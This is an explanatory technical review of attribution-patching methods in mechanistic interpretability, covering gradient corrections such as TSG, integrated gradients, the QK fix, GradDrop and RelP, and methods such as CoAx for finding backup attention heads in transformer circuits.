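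In the example, halving the scores (2, 2, 0) gives (1, 1, 0), and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. The adjusted gradient on the first score is 0.422 × 0.155, or about 0.066, more than twice the ordinary gradient of 0.030.

Differentiating a softmax at temperature 2 in the usual way would also introduce a factor of 1/2, which would bring the gradient back down to 0.033 and undo most of the correction. TSG leaves this factor out. According to PyHealth, a health-data software library with its own version of the method, TSG changes only the weights at which the gradient is evaluated, and the original code does the same.

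A gradient estimate needs a finite change in the score, so it can't predict the effect of setting a score to minus infinity. It can predict the effect of lowering a score from 2 to 0, the level of the third position:

| | One score lowered to 0 | Both scores lowered to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Estimate from the ordinary gradient | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Estimate from TSG | 0.13 | 0.26 |

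TSG predicts the joint loss almost exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts less than half of it. For a single score, however, the ordinary gradient's estimate is slightly too high and TSG's is three times too high. TSG overestimates because it assumes that all the interacting scores change together, and so assigns each score half of the joint effect.

Edin and colleagues used attention vectors from real models to plot the joint effect of removing the scores against three predictions: the ordinary gradient, TSG and the sum of the effects of removing each score alone. TSG gave larger values than the ordinary gradient where self-repair was strong. In the tests with three scores, on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, TSG approximated the joint effect better than the other two predictions did.

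### Why a temperature of 2

Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 based on results from one model, Gemma-2 2B, and two datasets. There is no theoretical reason for that exact value, but it is the default in their published software, *gim explain*, available on PyPI. When they later tried values from 1 to 100, the best one differed between models and datasets, and very high temperatures made the results worse.

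Changing the example slightly shows why one temperature can't suit every head. With scores of (5, 5, 0), lowering both large scores to 0 causes a drop of 0.33. TSG predicts 0.19 at a temperature of 2, which is too low, and 0.39 at a temperature of 3, which is too high. Both estimates are still much closer than the ordinary gradient's 0.02.

In a long text, a higher temperature can even reduce the gradient. Suppose two positions each have a score of 8 and a value of 1, and 998 others have a score and value of 0. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 spreads so much weight to the 998 that the weight on each of the two important positions falls from 0.43 to 0.05. The gradient on each of their scores falls from 0.061 to 0.044.

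TSG can also give credit to a position that the head hardly uses. Edin and colleagues argue that a component deserves credit only if it was contributing before the ablation. Even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived the shooting in Sarajevo, we wouldn't count cancer as a cause of his actual death. TSG doesn't make this distinction. For example, with scores of (5, 2, 0) and values of (1, 1, 0), the second position has a weight of only 0.05 and is mostly a backup for the first. TSG multiplies the gradient on the first score by 8 and the gradient on the second by 36, so the second gradient rises from 5% to 22% of the first.

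### Tests of the adjustment by itself

TSG is one of three changes in the full GIM method; the others alter how gradients pass through normalisation layers and multiplications. To separate the effects of the three changes, Edin and colleagues scored the input tokens, replaced the highest-scoring ones with spaces, and measured how far the output fell as a fraction of its original value. A larger fall is better, because it means that the high-scoring tokens mattered. The tests cover all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, but they evaluate scores for input tokens, not for the components of a circuit.

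Removing TSG from the full method changed the result by 0.03 or less in 21 of the 30 combinations. The larger changes included both gains and losses from using TSG. It raised the result for Qwen-2.5 3B on Twitter posts from 0.65 to 0.72, but lowered the result for Qwen-2.5 1.5B on FEVER from 0.62 to 0.51. The 1.5B model's gradients are about a hundred times larger than those of the other models, but Edin and colleagues could not establish that this caused the drop.

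Adding TSG alone to ordinary attribution patching was no more reliable. It raised the result in 11 combinations, lowered it in 15 and left four unchanged. TSG raised the result on five of the six datasets for Llama-3.2 1B but lowered it on five of the six for Llama-3.2 3B. On film reviews, the result rose from 0.34 to 0.57 for the 1B model and fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for the 3B model.

Edin and colleagues attribute this to the three changes working together, since the full method improves results much more than the separate changes do. They also acknowledge that raising the temperature affects the gradient in ways unrelated to self-repair, and that these effects may explain some of the improvement.

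## Where gradient estimates go wrong and how they are corrected

A gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in an activation, whereas an ablation usually makes a large one. This difference matters in several situations, including attention self-repair. The gradient can also be close to zero because an activation lies on a flat part of a function, or because two large effects nearly cancel. When an activation feeds both factors of a product, the gradient estimate of the ablation's effect can be too high.

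Some corrections bring the gradient estimate closer to the effect of ablating a single component. Others assign the component a share of the effect it has jointly with other components, which changes what the score measures.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

In the OR model, y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), the gradient on each input is 0 at the clean values (1, 1). *Integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over a path from the corrupted values to the clean ones:

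score of x₁ = (clean x₁ − corrupted x₁) × average of ∂y/∂x₁ along the path

On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. Its average over the path is 0.5, so each input scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, the full change in y. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) calls this property *completeness* and derives it from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The inputs of the AND model also score 0.5 each. In the stacked model, y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) × x₃, the scores are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75, so the method detects x₁ and x₂, which both noising and denoising miss.

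In the OR model, however, the noising effect of a single input is 0 and the denoising effect is 1, so 0.5 matches neither. The inputs receive credit because they move together. If x₁ moves from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 1, y never changes, and the average gradient equals the true noising effect of 0. Moving one activation at a time corrects only the error of the linear estimate. For example, if y = min(1, x) and x goes from 2 to 0, the average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the true effect of 1.

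Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) applied the idea to edge attribution patching in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Their method, EAP-IG, multiplies the change in an edge's activation by a gradient averaged over several blends of the two prompts. The original version blends the token embeddings and runs the model on each blend, so all the components change together. Five blends require five forward and five backward passes, and they only approximate the average over all blends. In the OR model, points at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 give each input a score of 0.4, because only two of the five lie on the slope.

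On subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that the EAP circuit with about 250 edges reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, while the EAP-IG and activation patching circuits of that size reproduced it well. The EAP circuit overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did. However, it probably lacked one crucial edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer.

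### Bending the path around flat stretches

A model's output can stay nearly flat along most of a straight path. Miglani and colleagues studied image classifiers, blending from a plain grey image to a photograph. In Inception-v3, the right label's logit completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path, on average. The pixel scores from the rest of the path had about 2.5 times the overall magnitude of those from the first part. They were positive for some pixels and negative for others, so they nearly cancelled in the total but still distorted the ranking of pixels. Leaving out the flat stretch produced rankings that better predicted which pixels mattered.

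Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found flat stretches in a language model too. For one edge on IOI, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method chooses a different path for each activation:

1. Start at the clean activation.
2. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation.
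3. Move the activation in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. Every step has the same length, however small the gradient is.
4. Repeat, then average the gradients at the points along the way and multiply by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, using five steps for both EAP-IG and EAP-GP and removing 97.5% of the model's edges:

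| Method | Behaviour kept, IOI | Behaviour kept, greater-than | Run time, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The gain on IOI is large, but EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG. Zhang and colleagues don't report how EAP-IG performs when given the same computing time.

The adjusted path also lacks some of the theoretical guarantees of integrated gradients. At a perfectly flat point, such as (1, 1) in the OR model, the gradient of the output distance is zero, so the path has no direction to follow. Real networks are rarely perfectly flat, but the direction of a tiny gradient may be mostly noise. The step rule does not guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation, and multiplying by the straight-line difference means the scores may not add up to the total change.

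On the two tasks where Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steps, four or five were enough, and using more sometimes made the circuit worse. They suspect that the gradients become small and unstable near the corrupted activation, so that additional full-length steps mostly add noise.

### Recomputing saturated attention

The softmax in an attention head is flat when one weight is close to 1. Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores (5, 0) and values (1, 0). Its output is 0.993, and the gradient on the first score is only 0.0066. If patching lowers that score from 5 to 0, the gradient estimate of the fall in output is 5 × 0.0066, or about 0.03. The actual fall is 0.49, because both weights become 0.5.

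Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind in Pythia-12B. They used the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" and the same prompt with Beijing, and plotted the true rank of every query, key, value and head output against its estimated rank. Many queries and keys with large effects had low estimates, and patching them often changed the attention weights substantially.

Their *QK fix* calculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

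estimated change = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · gradient with respect to the weights

In the example, the weights change by −0.493 and +0.493 and have gradients of 1 and 0, so the estimated loss of 0.493 is exact.

For queries, the fix combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much computation as the usual attention calculation. Keys are harder because each one needs its own patched softmax. But patching a key changes only one of the scores that a given query produces, and the other weights keep their proportions to one another. If the weight on the patched position goes from *s* to *s′*, every other weight is multiplied by (1 − *s′*)/(1 − *s*). This way, correcting the estimates for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

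The QK fix greatly reduced the number of underestimated queries and keys in Pythia-12B, but it doesn't remove attention self-repair. In the earlier example with two redundant positions, the true effect of lowering one score to 0 is a loss of only 0.04, and the fix returns that number instead of the joint loss of 0.27.

### When direct and indirect effects cancel

A component can add to the answer's logit directly and also cause later layers to subtract from it. Suppose that patching a component removes a direct contribution of 1.00, and that later layers respond by restoring 0.90. The true loss is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the response by 10%, the estimated response is 0.99 and the estimated loss is 0.01, a tenth of the true loss.

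Kramár and colleagues' remedy, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, which is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. They then average the absolute values of the estimates, with a small adjustment because a component's estimate is always zero when its own layer is blocked.

Suppose the model in the example has 36 layers and the whole response comes from one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and blocking any of the 34 other layers gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 34 × 0.01)/35, or about 0.04. This is still below the true loss of 0.10 but nearly four times the original estimate, which may be enough to move the component up the ranking.

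In Pythia-12B, GradDrop substantially improved the ranks of the most underestimated neurons. Kramár and colleagues examined three of these more closely. For two, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, which suggests strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low estimate, it must have occurred between indirect routes.

GradDrop needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if researchers reuse intermediate results. It is most useful for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompts, so averaging over many pairs also reduces the problem if researchers take absolute values before averaging. Otherwise, a component that helps on some prompts and hurts on others can still appear unimportant.

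AtP\* combines the QK fix and GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single prompt pairs. For many pairs, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons. They developed and tested these methods mainly for noising. On IOI, AtP\* predicted denoising effects noticeably less well than noising effects, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

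### Holding the normalisation scale constant

An ordinary gradient includes the repair that normalisation causes by rescaling the residual stream. Suppose the stream has two entries, and the logit is the first entry divided by the stream's length. If two components each add 0.5 to the first entry, the stream is (1, 0) and the logit is 1. Removing one component leaves (0.5, 0), and dividing by the new length of 0.5 gives a logit of 1 again. The noising effect and the gradient are both 0.

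*Layernorm freeze* treats the length as a constant during the backward pass, so the gradient on the first entry is 1 and each component scores 0.5. Edin and colleagues use it because it restores the credit that rescaling takes away. However, 0.5 overestimates the effect of removing one component.

Nanda had recommended the same change for a different purpose, to estimate the effect of patching an entire residual stream. If the stream goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), its length stays the same and the logit falls from 1 to 0. The ordinary gradient predicts no change, while the frozen version correctly predicts a drop of 1.

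Kramár and colleagues used a toy model consisting only of normalisation to work out when freezing makes the estimate more accurate. It helps when the clean and corrupted streams have the same length, or when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees, unless the corrupted stream is more than twice as long as the clean one. It usually makes the estimate less accurate when the two streams are similar, as they normally are after patching one head or neuron. Freezing is therefore a good choice for patching whole streams, or for deliberately ignoring repair by normalisation, but it can worsen the estimate for a single small ablation.

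In Edin and colleagues' tests on input tokens, removing layernorm freeze from the full GIM method lowered the result in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Six of the eight exceptions were in Qwen-2.5 3B, which did better without layernorm freeze on five datasets and equally well on the sixth.

### Products that count a change twice

Attention scores are products of queries and keys, and both factors depend on the residual stream. Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem with single numbers. Let the input be X = 3, and let the query be 4X = 12 and the key 5X = 15, so that their product is 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient with respect to X has one term for each factor:

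4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120

Multiplying by the change of 3 gives an estimate of 360, twice the true value. Each term holds the other factor at its full value, although both fall to zero together.

Edin and colleagues correct this by halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the input: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two branches of a gated MLP layer (one branch scales the other). They call the rule *gradient norm*. It gives exactly 180 in their example, but changing the example shows its limits:

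| Change | True loss | Gradient estimate | Halved estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes from 3 to 0 and feeds both factors | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| X goes from 3 to 2 and feeds both factors | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| X goes from 3 to 0 but feeds only the query | 180 | 180 | 90 |

The second row matters because counterfactual patching rarely sets an activation to zero. The third row concerns a limitation that Edin and colleagues acknowledge. Halving is too strong a correction when one head's output affects the query much more than the key, or the reverse. Integrated gradients gives the true loss in all three cases but requires several backward passes instead of one.

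Despite these problems, removing the halving rule from GIM lowered the result in all 30 combinations. Part of the rule's benefit may have little to do with double counting. The rule halves the gradient at every product along a route, so it also reduces the influence of long indirect routes relative to direct ones.

### Relevance-based backward rules

Freezing and halving both come from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a family of methods that pass a score backwards through a network and divide it among the inputs of each layer, usually keeping the total constant. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to attribution patching. It still multiplies by the change in activation, but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from the modified backward pass. It takes the same amount of compute as standard attribution patching.

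RelP holds the normalisation scale constant, halves the gradient in gated MLP layers, and uses the ordinary gradient for linear operations. It also has a rule for the nonlinear function in MLP layers. In GPT-2, this function is GELU, which multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1, and RelP treats this factor as constant.

At *x* = −0.75, GELU has an output of −0.17 and a slope of almost zero. Patching *x* to 0 would raise the output by 0.17, but the gradient estimate of this change is close to zero. The rule replaces the gradient with Φ(−0.75) = 0.227, which is the slope of the line from the current point to the origin, and 0.75 × 0.227 gives the correct 0.17. The rule is therefore exact for a replacement value of zero and approximate for others.

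Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, swapping the two names' roles in the corrupted version. The table gives the correlation with the patching results for some of the eight models, with ordinary attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
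| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP's improvement for MLP outputs is large in the GPT-2 models, but some of it may come from very few components. A single bad estimate can sharply lower this kind of correlation, and attribution patching is known to do badly on the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which acts as an extension of the token embedding. The test also patched the outputs of whole layers, where linear estimates are weakest, so the results don't show how much RelP would help with individual heads or neurons.

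For attention outputs, the gain was small in most models, and results for GPT-2 small were slightly worse. RelP did not change the gradient through the softmax. An existing relevance rule treats the attention weights as constants, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use it. Edin and colleagues object that this rule ignores every effect a component has through queries and keys.

RelP also found circuits of features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, and took a fraction of the computation to find.

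### Gradients that overrate early layers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a different pattern of error. Ye trained four-layer transformers with four heads per layer to reverse or sort lists of integers, then tested them on longer lists than those in training. Ye ranked the 16 heads and four MLP layers by gradient size and by how much mean-ablating each one reduced accuracy. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten training runs.

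The errors depended on layer depth. Across the ten sorting models, 31 of the 35 heads that the gradient most overrated were in the first two layers, and 24 of the 31 heads it most underrated were in the last two. Gradients were also smaller in later layers generally, regardless of what the heads there did.

Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to a component's *weights*, as is common in pruning. This measure ignores how far the component's activation would move between two prompts and whether the move would help or hurt, so the results don't show how accurate attribution patching is. The models are also tiny and trained on algorithmic tasks, and Ye leaves open whether the pattern occurs in pretrained language models.

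Ablating the overrated components one at a time lowered sorting accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this ratio divides it by the average drop from one component rather than by the sum of the drops. The count of 35 heads in ten models suggests that each joint ablation removed three or four components. If so, the individual drops would sum to roughly 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times that sum.

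The interaction is still strong, and it complicates the claim that the gradient overrated these components. On sorting, ablating the two most overrated components together reduced performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 points for the two most underrated, although both figures varied widely between runs. The gradient ranked the early components higher than single ablation did, but their joint effect may justify that ranking.

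### What a corrected gradient still misses

Every method in this section except Ye's multiplies the gradient, or its substitute, by the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations. A better backward pass therefore can't raise the score of a component whose activation is the same on both prompts.

The QK fix is designed to reproduce the result of patching one component, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues judge RelP by how well it does the same. For a redundant component, a more accurate estimate is therefore closer to the low score that single ablation gives.

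Integrated gradients can detect that kind of redundancy by moving the inputs together, but it misses some kinds of compensation. Suppose y = x + f, where f is a later component that always outputs 1 − x. Then y is 1 for every x, so the total gradient on x is zero everywhere on any path. GradDrop does give x some credit because one of its backward passes holds f constant, but it averages that result with the zeros from all the other passes.

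Researchers usually check gradient scores by patching the top-ranked components individually, which can undo the benefit of a correction. If they rank components with integrated gradients and then apply this check, they will find that x₁ in the OR model has no effect and discard it as a false positive.

Kramár and colleagues' test for missed components has a similar weakness. They patch random subsets of the components that AtP\* ranked low, and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. From this, they calculate an upper limit on the effect that AtP\* could have missed. Each component has a 1% or 3% chance of being included in a subset. At 1%, only one in a hundred subsets that contain x₁ also contains x₂, so the measured effect of x₁ averages 0.01, although removing both inputs would eliminate the whole output.

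## Finding components that matter only when others are removed

Gradients and single ablations are least informative about backup heads, which contribute most after other heads are removed. Several methods for finding such components change more than one part of the model at a time. These methods differ in what the researcher must know beforehand, how many runs they need, and which kinds of redundancy they can detect.

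### Why the intact model hides a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues base their proof that a dormant backup can look useless on a constructed example. Let q be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are ablated. Let b be the activation of a backup and n the activation of a useless component, both equal to 1 in the intact model. The output is

y = q + (1 − q) × b

The useless component doesn't appear in the formula at all.

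| | Backup | Useless component |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating it after the name movers | 1 | 0 |

The two components differ only once the name movers are gone.

The proof covers only scores computed from the first three quantities. Integrated gradients can distinguish the two components if everything changes together. As q and b rise from 0 to 1, the gradient on b is 1 − q, which averages 0.5, while the gradient on n is always 0. However, the version that Gong and colleagues tested on IOI scales one attention layer at a time. Name movers in the other layers stay active, and the method did little better than chance at finding the backups.

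Attention weights in the intact model can also help identify backups, without any gradients. In GPT-2 small, the eight documented backup heads attend from the last position to the correct name with an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this weight finds the backups very well, but only a researcher who already knows what the backups do would think to use it.

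### Splitting a joint effect into interactions

Finding every backup by brute force would mean ablating every possible combination of components. To see why smaller experiments aren't enough in general, start with two components, A and B. Their *cross-interaction* is the part of their joint effect that the single effects don't explain:

cross-interaction of A and B = joint effect − effect of A − effect of B

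The cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 in the OR model and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the AND model. It is positive when A matters more after B is removed. Its signs are the reverse of those for the interaction between a component and the rest of the model, because it subtracts in the other order.

Three components have three pairwise cross-interactions and one three-way cross-interaction. In the stacked model, y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) × x₃, the single effects of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0, 0 and 1. The pair x₁ and x₂ has a cross-interaction of +1, and the other two pairs have 0. These numbers add up to 2, but ablating all three components lowers y by only 1, so the three-way term must be −1.

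Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in their work on multiple mediators, prove that the same accounting works for a set of any size:

joint effect = sum of single effects + sum of cross-interactions over every subset of two or more

A set of *n* components has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each can have its own term. Testing every combination of the three name movers and eight backups would take 2,047 joint ablations. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it would take about 2 × 10⁴³.

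These terms can also be large outside IOI. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task and measured how strongly the model preferred later years. Ablating MLP layer 1 alone reduced this preference by 0.374 and layer 2 alone by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This positive cross-interaction suggests that the two layers partly do the same job. An earlier study of this task described the early layers mostly as a chain, in which each layer depends on those before it. A chain would make the cross-interaction negative, as it is for layers 0 and 1.

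A positive cross-interaction does not prove that one component backs up another. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. When the S-inhibition head L8H6 is ablated, the noising effect of the negative name mover L10H7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62. L10H7 does less harm because it lacks the signal from L8H6, and neither head replaces the other. To identify backup, a researcher has to look at the effects themselves as well as the sign of their difference.

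### Removing a known set and rescoring everything else

*Conditional co-ablation*, or CoAx, avoids the exponential search by starting from components that the researcher has already found. Gong and colleagues apply it to IOI as follows:

1. Ablate each of the 141 heads other than the name movers, one at a time, and record how all the logits change at the last position.
2. Ablate the three name movers together and record the new logits as a reference.
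3. Keep the name movers ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads again, and record how the logits change from the new reference.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3, and rank the heads by the result.

The method measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each token by the intact model's probability for it. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, as it should, because the model's probabilities stay the same. The method can be used without knowing the right answer.

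CoAx uses 283 forward passes per prompt, plus one run of the intact model, and no backward passes. Gong and colleagues ran it on 48 prompts with one GPU, which took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

In the subset decomposition, the change in a head's effect after the three name movers are removed equals the sum of all its cross-interactions with them: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. CoAx measures this sum but not the seven terms separately, so it doesn't show which name mover a backup replaces, and terms with opposite signs may cancel. The pairs alone identified the backups slightly less well, and measuring them would take 567 passes.

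Gong and colleagues judged each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Score for each head | Name movers present | Name movers ablated | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
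| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Comparing the two states helps far more than improving the estimate within one state. Ordinary attribution patching reaches 0.911 with one forward and backward pass in each state, so researchers could use it on models too large for thousands of ablations.

Despite its high ROC-AUC, CoAx ranks only four of the eight documented backups in its top eight, and about six in its top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them puts all eight in the top 20. Gong and colleagues still prefer subtraction, because the decomposition applies to it directly and division becomes unstable when a head's original effect is close to zero.

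### Checks on the ranking

The ranking might reflect only general damage to the model. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task, and size of the change in the logits. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts, compared with about 0.94 for removing the name movers. The heads that CoAx finds therefore depend on which heads the researcher removes.

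The choice of the initial set therefore matters, although the set doesn't have to be complete. Removing only one of the three name movers gave 0.94. Adding four heads from outside the circuit did more harm, lowering the result from 0.94 to 0.74. CoAx can't choose the initial set, and a researcher who chooses it by noising scores may leave out a name mover like L9H6, which has a negative noising effect.

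The labels could also have favoured CoAx, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of labels from the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little to the answer. They found five, including three documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on these labels, and single ablation scored 0.444, slightly worse than chance.

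Finding heads whose effects grow still leaves open whether those heads repair the behaviour. Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, while the direct effects change much more:

| Heads | Direct effect, intact model | Direct effect, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

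The documented backups gain 1.11 and the remaining 133 heads gain 1.16, so the backups account for only about half of the change among attention heads. Those 133 heads include the negative name movers, whose suppressive effect weakens.

With the name movers ablated, freezing the documented backup heads at their outputs from the intact model removed a further 0.57 of the logit difference. Freezing CoAx's top eight heads in the same way removed 0.90, and freezing eight random heads removed 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

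However, the size of the loss is a poor guide to whether a method has found the backups. GradDrop's top eight heads include none of them, yet freezing those eight caused a loss of 1.36, because so much of the repair comes from components other than the backups. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the change in their direct effect, the top eight repeatedly included the negative name mover L10H7, and freezing that set caused a loss of 1.62.

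The evidence beyond the IOI backups is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests, one for each combination of four groups of heads and three forms of prompt. In each, they compared CoAx scores with the loss from freezing each head individually. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12.

In each of eight other models, removing the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads that CoAx selected did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads. But in three of the eight, removing heads selected by single ablation did more damage than removing CoAx's, so rescoring does not consistently improve the selection.

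### Which IOI heads are really backups?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only one of the four backups that behave like name movers clearly matters more after the name movers are removed. This seems to contradict the usual account of IOI, which suggests that all four should.

| Head | Behaviour | Noising effect, intact model | Change after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 |
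| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| L11H2 | Attends to the first "John" | −0.359 | +0.596 |

The eight heads gain 0.13 on average, but more than half of the total gain comes from L11H2, which switches from hurting the task to helping it. Gong and colleagues also found that removing the name movers raises the average backup head's effect on the logit difference from 0.046 to 0.102. Both studies therefore show that the group responds to the removal. Their results differ on individual heads, largely because of what each study measured.

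| | Replacement activation | Main measure | What identifies a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mean over ABC prompts | Direct effect on the logit difference | A large effect after the name movers go |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero | Change in all the logits | Growth in the effect |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Activation from a paired ABC prompt | Total effect on the logit difference | Growth in the effect |

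Wang and colleagues chose heads whose direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold after the knockout. A head that already contributed enough before the knockout could pass this test without changing. L10H10 has a noising effect of about 0.1 whether or not the name movers are present, so it may be a weak additional name mover rather than a backup.

A direct effect can also grow when the total effect doesn't. Suppose ablating the name movers makes another head add 0.2 more to the right name, but later heads would restore 0.2 if that head were ablated too. The head's direct effect has risen by 0.2, but its total effect has stayed the same.

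Gong and colleagues' figures suggest that the backups compensate for one another to some extent. With the name movers ablated, removing the eight backups one at a time lowers performance by a total of about 0.82, while removing them together lowers it by 1.02. With the name movers present, removing all eight lowers it by only 0.30. The group is clearly a backup for the name movers, even if some members show no increase in effect when tested alone.

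A response that raises both names' logits equally also leaves the logit difference unchanged, but CoAx would count it. For each documented backup, less than 1% of the effect CoAx measures lies in the direction that separates the two names. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the ratio of the two effects, all eight backups were in the top 20, including the three that barely respond in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data.

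The choice of replacement activation is a less likely explanation. Gong and colleagues repeated the CoAx ranking with mean activations and with randomly drawn ones. The ranking identified the documented backups slightly better with either kind than with zeros. But the replacements came from other IOI prompts, not from paired ABC prompts. An activation from an ABC prompt may preserve some signal that a name mover is active, which could keep a backup inactive.

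Other evidence doesn't settle the matter for individual heads. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the output of two name movers, L10H1 showed no measurable response, which fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' result. But L10H6 showed no measurable response either, even though its direct effect tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers.

L10H2 best fits the strict sense of a backup, since its effect on the answer rises sixfold. Whether L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 are backups depends on whether the term refers to a head's own contribution, its effect on the whole vocabulary, or its effect on the choice between the two names. If the eight heads are used to test new methods, the results will probably depend on this definition too.

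### Searching in both directions

CoAx requires a known starting set. Chen and colleagues instead run an existing circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and keep the same number of connections each time. They then sort the connections by comparing the two circuits:

- A connection that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate.
- A connection that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate.
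- A connection that appears in both belongs to an ADDER gate, in which the inputs contribute independently.

To find one circuit with all three kinds, they minimise the sum of a noising error and a denoising error. For the noising error, they run the clean prompt, give every connection outside the circuit its corrupted value, and measure how far the output moves. For the denoising error, they run the corrupted prompt and give every connection outside the circuit its clean value. Leaving out one input of an OR gate causes no noising error but a large denoising error, because restoring that input alone switches the gate on.

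This takes roughly twice as much computation as the original search, and it works with several search methods. Chen and colleagues tried it with edge attribution patching, ACDC (which tests connections one after another and discards those with little effect) and Edge Pruning (which learns which connections to keep).

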